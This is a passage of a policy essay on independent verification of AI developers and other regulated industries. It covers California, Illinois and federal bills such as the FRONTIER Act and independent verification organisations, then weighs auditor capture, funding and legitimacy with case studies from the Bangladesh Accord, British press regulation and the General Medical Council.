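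It is unclear why a developer would hire an IVO. Ball's proposal would have protected certified companies from some lawsuits, but SB 813 only lets a court consider an audit as evidence. Demand would have to come from customers, insurers or other laws. California legislators have tried to require audits, but the committee's analysis lists several bills that lost their audit requirements before passing, including SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law. Trade associations had argued that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. That is a reason to build up the industry before requiring audits, but auditors may not stay in business long without clients.

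According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only auditors listed in it may sell the kinds of AI audit that the law covers. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. If the agency checks what applicants tell it, this is better than the federal register of ethics boards, which accepted GAO's fictitious board.

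Legislators weakened the rule on auditors changing jobs. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company while they take part in the audit. That would have covered the PCAOB employee who leaked inspection lists while looking for work at KPMG. It would not stop an auditor from treating a company leniently and applying for a job there afterward, although a separate rule against relationships that impair independence might catch the worst cases.

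Registration fees go into a special fund, but the agency can spend the money only when the legislature appropriates it. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered, each would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year to cover that, enough to keep out small firms. If the fees were lower, taxpayers would have to make up the difference or the agency would have to check less.

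Other governments may copy what California decides. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Illinois requires audits and Connecticut plans a trial

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires developers of large foundation models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028 if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law of its kind. The revenue threshold is much harder to dodge than the test in New York City's hiring law, which lets each employer decide for itself whether it needs an audit.

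Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The auditor gets access to the material it needs, and the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

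The developer still writes the framework, so a developer that promises 50 test questions a year about biological weapons would comply by asking 50, even if another promises and asks 5,000. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for AI. Such an audit would still catch a developer that promised a test and skipped it, and it is close to what auditors already know how to do.

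Connecticut chose a pilot, while Virginia ordered a study. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes the April version of Connecticut's bill, under which the state's consumer protection department could approve up to five organisations to verify compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. A research institute outside the department would evaluate the pilot and make recommendations.

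A pilot could test whether assigned inspectors do better in AI, as they did in Gujarat. The department could assign verifiers at random to half the participating companies, let the other half choose their own, and have a second verifier repeat some of the work. The results would be rough with only a few companies, but if every company chooses its own verifier, evaluators will have no assigned verifiers to compare them with.

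### What an IVO would judge under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more representatives from each party (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Fathom (2026) called it the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification.

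The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of the most advanced models by size:

- **Large developers** have had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework, much as in Illinois. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence.
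- **Very large developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

A developer falls into a group only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but not yet sold anything would need neither an audit nor an IVO, however dangerous its model. The official in charge, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

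The IVO must decide whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack. Larkfield's missed emergencies would not count because each patient's death would be a separate incident.

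Suppose a model is likely to bring benefits worth $50 billion a year, and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the yearly chance of catastrophe is below

$50 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 5 per cent

A model with a 4 per cent chance would pass. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would cut that chance to 2 per cent, preventing an average of $20 billion of harm a year. On a literal reading, the developer would not need to take it, because the model already passes. A better standard would also require any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The under secretary might be able to add this requirement through the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

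Nobody can reliably tell a 4 per cent chance from a 6 per cent chance of something that has never happened. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, which the developer knows most about and has every reason to be optimistic about. Two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one. The under secretary has to approve each IVO's methods and can consult expert panels, which should limit the differences between IVOs. But Congress would have settled only that some benefits can justify a risk of catastrophe, leaving officials and specialists to decide how much of that risk the public should accept in return for a useful product.

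### Who would check the IVO?

The FRONTIER Act would solve several problems that inspectors have had elsewhere. METR could not search OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI set the limits of METR's inquiry. Under the Act, an IVO would have a legal right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to disclose any limits on its work. A developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day.

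An IVO would report at least every six months, and the under secretary and the developer would receive the report at the same time. Audit firms, by contrast, have 30 days to dispute a draft before the PCAOB finishes its report. A developer might still see an informal draft, because the bill does not forbid IVOs from sharing one. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days and explain each redaction. Federal or state attorneys general who thought the developer had removed too much could ask the under secretary to review the full text.

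The bill's strongest protection against leniency is that the under secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models it verified were not safe enough. The IVO can keep its licence if it reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule resembles the "vigilant" incentive in Bova and colleagues' model, which punishes missed failures instead of rewarding discoveries. But the exception also gives the IVO a reason to list every conceivable weakness with a remedy for each, which could protect its licence while giving the government very little useful information.

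Revocation also depends on somebody noticing the mistake. The under secretary could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, as a back-check. But the bill does not require back-checks, and the same IVO could carry out the second assessment. Regular checks would add little work. If there were five very large developers, their IVOs would produce at least ten reports a year, so repeating 20 per cent of them, the share of readings that researchers repeated in Gujarat, would take about two extra assessments. The regulations could require that the reports be chosen at random and checked by a different IVO.

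The threat of revocation might be hard to carry out. If two IVOs served five developers and one lost its licence, the other would have to take on all the work at once. The licensing provisions do not specify what would happen to the developers in the meantime.

An IVO that missed a danger would face few other consequences. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Even then, victims would need clear and convincing proof, and an IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the under secretary's guidance could not be held liable. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied, because nobody was physically hurt. The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent their findings, but its verification section sets no fine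 for doing so.

The threat of losing its licence would therefore have to provide nearly all the deterrence for an IVO. Under the invented figures used earlier for Larkfield's certifier, a licence would need to be worth $110 million in future profit. An IVO with several very large clients might have that much to lose, but a new one with a single client probably would not, and it would also have the greatest need to keep its client happy.

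The bill leaves some familiar dangers to regulations, which the under secretary would have to issue within 180 days. For the yearly compliance audits, the bill itself would ban pay that depends on the result and financial ties between auditor and developer, but its verification section contains no such rule for IVOs. The under secretary would write their conflict-of-interest rules, including any limits on changing jobs and on how developers pay them. The only obvious obstacle to regulations that assign IVOs to developers through a common fund is that the bill requires each developer to "retain" its own, which a court might read as a right to choose.

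GAO would also report to Congress every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. But the bill does not require GAO to check whether the assessments are right, a gap GAO also found in the oversight of ethics boards. GAO could test IVOs much as it tested those boards, for example by asking a developer to plant a known weakness before an assessment.

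Fathom expects much of this to come from competition. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, called for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The revocation rule tries to make IVOs accountable for outcomes. But if the rules work, catastrophes will be too rare to show which IVOs are good. The developer will also choose which IVO to use.

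### Would developers have to act on the findings?

A very large developer would have 14 days to tell its IVO what it planned to do about each report. The IVO would then give its opinion on whether the plan was adequate, and the developer would have to include that opinion in a report to the under secretary. The verification section does not itself require the developer to make the changes, and leaves the regulations to define when correction is compulsory. If the regulations were weak, an IVO could end up criticising the same developer for years without result, as the nuclear industry's INPO did with the Peach Bottom plant.

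If an IVO found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The secretary's power would cover all developers of frontier models, even those too small to need an audit. A public official would make the decision, so developers could not complain, as Alpine did about FINRA, that a private body had shut them down before any agency looked at the case.

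The secretary of commerce would also be free to do nothing, as the FAA was when it let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could overrule them in either direction. A president friendly or hostile to a developer could therefore have a lot of influence over the outcome.

State attorneys general offer a partial safeguard. Those who opted in would receive the reports and could sue developers for fines. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case, so a federal attorney general who wanted to protect a developer could file first and then pursue the case weakly.

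Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a narrower bill that Anthropic has offered Congress. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them, but the payment could not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act has the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage, but it covers more kinds of danger, such as chemical and nuclear weapons, and its IVOs must have their methods approved as well as register.

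Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic replied to Politico that the draft contained the policies it had promoted since June. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's June framework also suggested government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent. That is closer to Kalkar and colleagues' common fund than anything in the FRONTIER Act's verification section, and it would protect evaluators' independence better than a ban on paying them by result.

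### Money, staff and the starting date

The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a yearly fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The sections that create the licensing system include no fee. The under secretary's staff would have to judge each IVO's methods, read its reports and order repeat assessments. Unless Congress provided money another way, they would depend on annual appropriations, as the federal testing centre, CAISI, does. Extending the fee to cover licensing would be an easy improvement, because the salaries of a few dozen engineers would be a small sum for companies that have each spent at least $10 billion.

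The bill seems designed to handle a shortage of inspectors like the one that followed the EU's medical device reform. Very large developers would not need an IVO until one year after the under secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. Even if the regulations arrived on time and the first licence came the same day, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law. If no organisation qualified, it would never begin. A shortage would therefore cause a visible delay instead of weaker inspections. But an under secretary who disliked the scheme could stop it by licensing nobody.

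A single IVO with capacity for one client would be enough to start the countdown for every developer. If five developers then needed an IVO and only one existed, the under secretary would face pressure to approve doubtful applicants quickly. Starting the duty only when the licensed IVOs could serve every developer would avoid this, but it would add more delay.

### State laws and the revised bill

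An earlier draft of the federal scheme, the Great American AI Act, came out in June. Under it, a large developer would have hired a licensed IVO to check both its compliance with the law and the adequacy of its safeguards. The July bill split the two jobs and gave the compliance check to unlicensed auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

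*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The July bill's sponsors still promised a single national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting. But by December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not override stronger state laws, and it set no binding federal safety standards.

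If state laws stay in place, a developer might need one audit for Illinois, another for Washington and perhaps more later. California's SB 813 is meant to reduce this duplication by accepting reports that a company has prepared for similar requirements. But a second set of auditors would be valuable if the federal scheme went wrong. When the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget, no state body was ready to take over inspecting the auditors of listed companies. If a future president appointed an under secretary who licensed lax IVOs, Illinois's audits would continue.

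### Should the government do the testing itself?

Two other federal proposals rely less on private certifiers. In November, two Democrats and a Republican outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, give the government emergency powers and let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Transformer, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

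Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for their next contract, which would remove the conflict of interest that the FRONTIER Act leaves in place. Schiff had already called for independent monitors inside AI companies in September, and argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require them at every company. Cultural capture would remain a risk whoever paid the evaluators, so the government would need enough staff to rotate them.

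IVOs may also save the government little work if the law covers only a few companies. Hadfield and Clark expected government to save effort by supervising a few private regulators instead of many companies. If only five developers are large enough to need an IVO, and each hires a different one, the government would supervise five IVOs instead of five developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues, in response to another proposal for private assessors, that with roughly five leading laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Using the invented figures from earlier, yearly audits of five developers would need the equivalent of 12 or 13 full-time specialists. A federal agency could plausibly hire that many, although it would struggle to match AI companies' salaries. IVOs might be able to pay more, and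 they would make more sense if the law later covered hundreds of smaller companies such as Larkfield.

Government testing would be more exposed to politics, as CAISI already is. The SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals would give government evaluators legal authority without necessarily making them independent of the president. If models needed approval before release, regulators would also face the FDA's trade-off between hasty decisions and long delays. Models change much faster than drugs, so the delays would be more frequent.

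Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared the regulation he wants to the FAA's. In a June essay he proposed compulsory testing by qualified third parties and giving the government power to block models that fail. The FAA had the power to block the 737 MAX, but Boeing's own employees did much of the testing and did not pass on what they found. The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators to report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would be a clear improvement.

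Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, the company checks its own product and declares that it complies for most systems that the law treats as high-risk, such as software for hiring or lending. A notified body is required mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need one. Larkfield's chatbot would probably be a medical device, so it would go through the same overstretched certifiers as a hip implant, while a program that rejects job applicants would need no outside inspection.

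The Act relies on a public supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office, to oversee the most capable general-purpose models. Developers must evaluate their own models and manage the most serious risks. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a danger, and the Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Developers cannot choose those experts, so they cannot pick lenient ones. But the experts do not inspect every model, only those the Commission decides to have them test.

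The EU has also struggled to keep to its timetable. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

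## Which designs keep public confidence when state and industry are both distrusted?

The AI laws and bills of 2026 mostly try to make certifiers honest. They do less to convince people who distrust both the government that licenses a certifier and the company that pays it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy, input (people's say in a decision) and output (how well the decision works for them). Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds a third, "throughput", which is the quality of the process in between, including how open it is and whether officials have to answer for it.

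For Larkfield's certifier, input legitimacy could mean seats for patients on its board. Throughput could mean published test methods and a hearing for anyone who disputes a result. Output would be fewer missed emergencies. *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) argues that good process is indispensable but cannot replace participation or results. Patients care most about results but find them hardest to see, so a new certifier would have to rely on participation and process for some years.

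People also disagree about what they want from an overseer. Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* sorts their demands into four kinds: that it follow the law and fair procedure, pursue the right goals, do its job well, and represent the people affected. These demands can be incompatible. For example, companies often want most of a board's seats to go to experts who know the industry, while campaign groups want a board that resembles the public.

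An overseer that tries to please everyone can lose support. Black cites research finding that ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, repeatedly changed its membership and procedures to satisfy its critics and was left with little support from any of them. She also notes that acceptance based on self-interest does not last as long as acceptance based on principle. A developer that hires an IVO for protection from lawsuits may lose interest if a court weakens that protection.

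### Giving a third party the regulator's powers

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue in *Responsive Regulation* that most inspectors and companies cooperate best when the same few people deal with each other for years, but that this also gives a company the chance to win an inspector over. In an example they take from the political scientist John Scholz, a factory can either look for good ways to cut its sulphur pollution or do as little as possible, while the regulator can either overlook technical breaches or insist on every rule.

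| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Factory makes a real effort | 100 tons removed, at a cost of $2m | 125 tons removed, at a cost of $4m |
| Factory evades the rules | 50 tons removed, at a cost of $1m | 75 tons removed, at a cost of $3m |

The factory saves $1 million by evading whatever the regulator does, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by being strict whatever the factory does. If the factory evades and the regulator is strict, they remove 75 tons for $3 million, when they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million. Over many years they can do better if the regulator stays flexible while the factory makes an effort, but becomes strict when the factory cheats.

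That stops working if the regulator becomes too sympathetic to the factory. Suppose each ton of sulphur does $40,000 of harm, so 25 tons do $1 million. Strictness towards a cheating factory then gains the public $1 million and costs the factory $2 million. A regulator that gives the factory's money a weight of *w* and the public's a weight of 1 − *w* will let the cheating go if

2*w* > 1 − *w*, which means *w* > ⅓

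The factory can then evade every year. It saves $1 million compared with making an effort, and the public suffers another $2 million of harm.

Ayres and Braithwaite point out that some sympathy for firms is useful. A regulator with none would make a cooperative factory spend another $2 million to prevent $1 million of harm. But with these figures, a regulator sympathetic enough to avoid that waste is also too sympathetic to punish cheating.

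Their answer is tripartism, which brings a public-interest group into the dealings between regulator and company. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. If the regulator was lenient with a factory that cheated, the group could prosecute the factory. In Larkfield's case, a patients' group could read the failed tests, sit in on talks about how to fix the chatbot, and sue if nobody fixed it.

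The group can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms could defend the quality of cars, so an ambulance service that has to deal with the chatbot's mistakes might suit Larkfield. But they write that tripartism will not work unless the group has money and technical advice as well as rights, and they propose that the state help pay for experts.

Ayres and Braithwaite call their case for tripartism purely theoretical, although most Australian states had recently given union safety representatives rights similar to those they proposed. A review, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, objects that they do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. Braithwaite has kept to the idea, and maintains in *Responsive regulation*, on his website, that without a third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power".

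### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered workers back inside. TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's breast implants, had audited working conditions at one of the factories the previous year. It said its audit did not cover the building's structure. The government had few inspectors, and some members of parliament owned garment factories, so workers had good reason to distrust both the state and the private auditors.

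Three weeks later, two global union federations agreed on a new inspection scheme with Western clothing brands. *Thirteen years on* (2026), written by IndustriALL, one of the federations, reports that 43 brands from 13 countries signed the scheme, called the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and factory owners had none. The neutral chair came from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. The brands paid for the scheme according to how much they bought from Bangladesh, and the Accord's own engineers inspected the factories and published their findings.

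The Accord required brands to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, and a court could enforce the award. The unions brought two such cases in 2016, and in one settlement a brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. The Accord therefore gave unions the three powers that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, but through a private contract instead of a law.

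Just Style (2020) reported that factories had completed 91 per cent of the repairs by January 2020. Only 273 factories had finished everything on their initial lists, while 1,173 had done 90 per cent of the work.

The RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), named after the ready-made garment industry, took over the inspections later that year. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) lists 156,325 fire, electrical and structural hazards found at 1,773 factories up to June 2026. Inspectors had confirmed repairs to 81 per cent of them. This figure does not mean that factories have become less safe since 2020, because later inspections added 60,413 hazards to the count and the calculation method changed. But about 30,000 hazards, or roughly 17 per factory, had no confirmed repair. Factories said they had already fixed about a third of these.

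Percentages like this give every hazard equal weight, so a factory with new wiring and sound columns could score well even if a locked fire exit would trap its workers in a fire.

Boiler repairs are further behind. The RSC had confirmed repairs to 13 per cent of 23,871 boiler hazards, but its regular follow-up visits began only in June 2025. It dealt with the most dangerous boilers first. Of 641 with critical defects, about half had confirmed repairs and the rest were out of use. The delay matters because in 2017 a boiler explosion killed 13 people at the Multifabs factory, which the Accord had inspected for other hazards but not for boiler safety.

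A rival scheme makes it harder to credit the union seats for the repairs. North American brands, including Walmart and Gap, ran the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety without unions as equal partners. It reported that 93 per cent of its repairs were complete when it closed at the end of 2018. Each scheme reported its own figures and may have counted repairs differently. Both made a factory's orders depend on its repairs, which may have mattered more than who sat on the board.

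### Did workers benefit?

For *Paradigm Shift or Business as Usual?*, Kabeer, Huq and Sulaiman collected the views of 1,500 workers through a survey and focus groups. Workers at factories covered by the Accord or the Alliance had higher pay, once overtime and bonuses were included, and less compulsory overtime than workers at other factories. However, the study combined the two schemes, so it cannot show whether the Accord's equal union seats helped. Brands may also have chosen factories that were already better.

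*The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020) used six rounds of a national labour survey to compare garment workers across the country with a synthetic control, a mix of other workers weighted to match garment workers' conditions before the collapse. Working conditions improved after 2013, but a summary of the paper reports that women's pay rose only briefly and that by 2016 they had lost about 20 per cent of their wages. The share with a written contract may also have fallen, by 19 percentage points. The proposed explanation is that employers recovered the cost of better conditions by paying women less.

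The study covers everything that changed after Rana Plaza, including a higher minimum wage, so it does not show that the Accord lowered anyone's pay. It does give a reason to let workers speak for themselves on more than safety. A worker might well accept a lower wage in exchange for a safer factory, but an inspector who checks only safety would not find out that her wage had fallen.

Clean Clothes Campaign's *Excessive employer influence is weakening worker safety protections in Bangladesh's garment industry* reports that the Accord is credited with saving thousands of lives. The campaign is a witness to the agreement, so it is not a neutral source. A firmer estimate would compare deaths at covered factories with deaths at similar factories outside the scheme.

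Evidence of confidence in the Accord is mostly indirect. Its successor, the International Accord, reports that 300 brands have signed. That suggests brands find it useful, perhaps partly because European law now expects them to check their suppliers. Workers have also used its complaints system, and IndustriALL counts more than 1,831 complaints resolved. The workers who complained probably did not think it was pointless or dangerous, but the figure does not show how many others stayed silent.

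### Who should run the successor?

Factory owners and the government wanted the Accord to leave Bangladesh. A court order would have closed its office, but in May 2019 the parties agreed that it could stay for another 281 working days and then hand its work to the RSC, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2019). The Accord had kept the state and the factory owners out of its decisions, which made it more independent but left it with few allies when they opposed it.

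The RMG Sustainability Council's *Governance* describes a board of 18 seats, six each for brands, unions and the local industry, with an ILO official as neutral convener. Clean Clothes Campaign objects that brands and factory owners together hold two-thirds of the seats, but brands and unions do too. If a simple majority decides, brands can settle any dispute between owners and unions by siding with either. Under the Accord, brands needed the support of the unions or the chair.

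In February 2025, three labour rights groups, Clean Clothes Campaign, Maquila Solidarity Network and Worker Rights Consortium, argued in *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* that owners' influence had weakened enforcement and delayed boiler inspections. Some factories that the RSC had expelled for failing to make repairs were still exporting, even to brands that had signed the Accord. The groups had opposed the new structure from the start, but the RSC's own figures support them on boilers. The Accord began a boiler pilot in 2018, and regular follow-up visits started seven years later. That period includes the pandemic, so owners are only one possible cause of the delay.

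In Clean Clothes Campaign's *BGMEA Issues Statement with False Claims and Unsubstantiated Commitments*, the groups had also complained that the RSC was not publishing repair data or board minutes. The RSC has since started publishing quarterly repair figures.

A newer dispute illustrates Black's point about incompatible demands. International Accord's *Statement* (2025) announced that the complaints system was due to expand beyond health and safety in November 2025. The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025) reports that the factory owners' association told its members not to answer the new kinds of complaint. Adding board seats would not make both sides happy with the same rule, because workers who had lost pay had an interest in a wider system, while owners had agreed to safety inspections and did not want the RSC judging how they treated staff in general.

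### British newspapers and the regulator they avoided

In 2011 the British public learned that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl. The newspapers' own complaints body had earlier failed to uncover the scale of hacking at the paper. Few people wanted politicians to take over, since newspapers are supposed to investigate politicians. Lord Justice Leveson, who led the public inquiry that followed, therefore had to design oversight that neither newspapers nor politicians controlled.

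His 2012 report proposed that publishers set up a regulator independent of editors, and that a separate body check whether it met certain standards. A royal charter created this second body, the Press Recognition Panel. Ministers do not choose its members, and neither MPs nor serving editors can join it. Changing the charter requires a two-thirds majority in each house of Parliament, which protects the panel from any one government.

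Most large publishers stayed outside the system anyway. They set up the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has never applied for recognition. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* handle complaints themselves. In 2016 the panel recognised another regulator, Impress, whose members are mostly small publishers. Many newspapers argued that a panel created by royal charter was still a form of state control, even though it excluded ministers.

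Impress also had trouble with funding. It took no money from ministers or large publishers, so it had to find another funder. Most of its early funding came from a family charity of Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*. Critics of Impress distrusted Mosley too, and newspapers used the funding to question its independence.

Parliament had tried to push publishers into the system with a law under which a newspaper outside a recognised regulator could have had to pay the other side's legal costs even if it won a case. Ministers never brought that rule into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Without it, large publishers had little to gain from joining. California's SB 813 has much the same problem, because an AI developer that ignores its IVOs loses very little.

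Most of IPSO's board members come from outside the newspaper industry, and IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million. It did not fine anyone in its first ten years. The lack of fines alone doesn't show whether newspapers behaved better than before or IPSO was reluctant to punish the publishers that fund it.

Surveys also do not establish whether the reforms raised public confidence. The Reuters Institute at Oxford found that about half of British people trusted most news in 2015 and little more than a third did in 2024. But these figures measure trust in news in general, which arguments over Brexit and the spread of social media probably affected more than any regulator did. They are also no evidence that IPSO's lay majority gained the public's trust.

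### Doctors who no longer control their regulator

Doctors must register with the General Medical Council (GMC) to practise medicine in Britain, so they cannot avoid their regulator as newspapers can. For most of the GMC's history, doctors controlled it. In the late 1990s an inquiry began into children's heart surgery in Bristol, where too many babies had died. In 2000 a court convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor, of murdering 15 patients, and a later inquiry identified 215 victims. The GMC had let Shipman go on practising after he was convicted of drug offences in 1976.

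The Shipman inquiry concluded in 2004 that the GMC had too often put doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety. At the start of the decade the GMC had more than 100 members, most of them doctors. By 2009 it had 24, half of them lay people, and doctors no longer elected any of them. In 2013 it shrank again, to six doctors and six lay members.

Other reforms came around the same time. A separate tribunal now hears cases against doctors, every doctor must pass a check roughly every five years, and another public body can challenge rulings it considers too lenient. Even if doctors have become safer since, nobody could easily tell how much the lay members contributed.

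Public trust in doctors hardly changed. Ipsos polls have asked the British public since 1983 which professions they trust to tell the truth. Roughly nine in ten people trusted doctors around the time of Shipman's conviction, and well over eight in ten still did in the early 2020s. The polls did not ask about the GMC. The scandals harmed the GMC's reputation among politicians much more than doctors' reputation among patients, so the reforms could not have restored public trust in doctors, which had never been lost.

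Doctors grew angrier with the General Medical Council (GMC) as it became more independent of them. Hadiza Bawa-Garba was a trainee paediatrician convicted of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died in her care. In 2017 a tribunal suspended her for a year. The GMC thought that too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off in January 2018. Thousands of doctors gave money for her appeal, arguing that an understaffed hospital shared the blame, while Jack's parents wanted her struck off. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August. Whatever the GMC did, it would have lost the confidence of either the parents or many of the doctors whose fees pay for it.

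An AI certifier would face such cases too. If Larkfield's chatbot missed one emergency in 900, the family of a patient who died would want it off the market. Larkfield's engineers might reply that callers would have waited even longer for a human adviser.

### The Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a US non-profit founded by large hospital systems and universities, with Microsoft and Google among its members. In late 2023 some of its leaders proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test medical AI. Hospitals that could not test a product themselves would rely on the laboratories' results. Federal health officials helped write the proposal, and two held non-voting seats on CHAI's board.

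The plan resembled a market of IVOs, and critics attacked it as industry control. Start-ups feared that large hospital systems would run the laboratories and judge products that competed with their own. A small company like Larkfield might have had to submit its chatbot to a hospital group that was building its own. In 2024, Republican members of Congress warned that the FDA might outsource its work to a body with conflicts of interest. The federal officials left the board that year.

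CHAI's standing weakened further after the change of president. In 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, made clear that his department did not support it. CHAI focused more on guidance for hospitals, some of it written with the Joint Commission, which accredits them.

The evidence did not fully support the charge of capture. Large members might have influenced the laboratories' decisions in their own favour, but the laboratories had made hardly any. Statements about CHAI by politicians and competitors also do not show whether patients or hospital staff would have trusted its tests.

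CHAI's difficulties show that "industry" can be too broad a category for allocating seats. Larkfield may distrust a board dominated by Microsoft and Google as much as its patients do. The officials on the board also went from an advantage to a liability. Black describes how regulators borrow legitimacy by linking themselves to bodies that people already accept. In the United States, Republicans and Democrats trade places in their distrust of government after an election, so legitimacy borrowed from an administration may last only as long as that administration.

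### Which designs have evidence behind them?

The table compares these bodies with others that have used similar designs and shows whether each design has evidence of effectiveness, public confidence, both or neither.

| Design | Examples | Evidence for | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced seats | Bangladesh Accord | Effectiveness, weakly | Factories made most repairs, but a scheme without equal union seats reported similar progress |
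| Lay majority or half | FINRA, IPSO, GMC | Neither | Advisers reoffended under FINRA's public majority; other reforms hide any effect at the GMC |
| Assigned inspectors | Gujarat | Effectiveness | Reports became more accurate and pollution fell, but fees and back-checks changed too |
| Levy funding | PCAOB, Germany's accounting panel | Neither | One levy paid for hundreds of staff and the other for about 15 |
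| Published findings | Bangladesh Accord, New York's hiring audits | Neither | The Accord's effect is hard to separate from its other rules; few New York employers published audits |
| Public back-checks | Gujarat, PCAOB | Both | Auditors did better work when someone checked it, and investors reacted more to accounts under PCAOB oversight |
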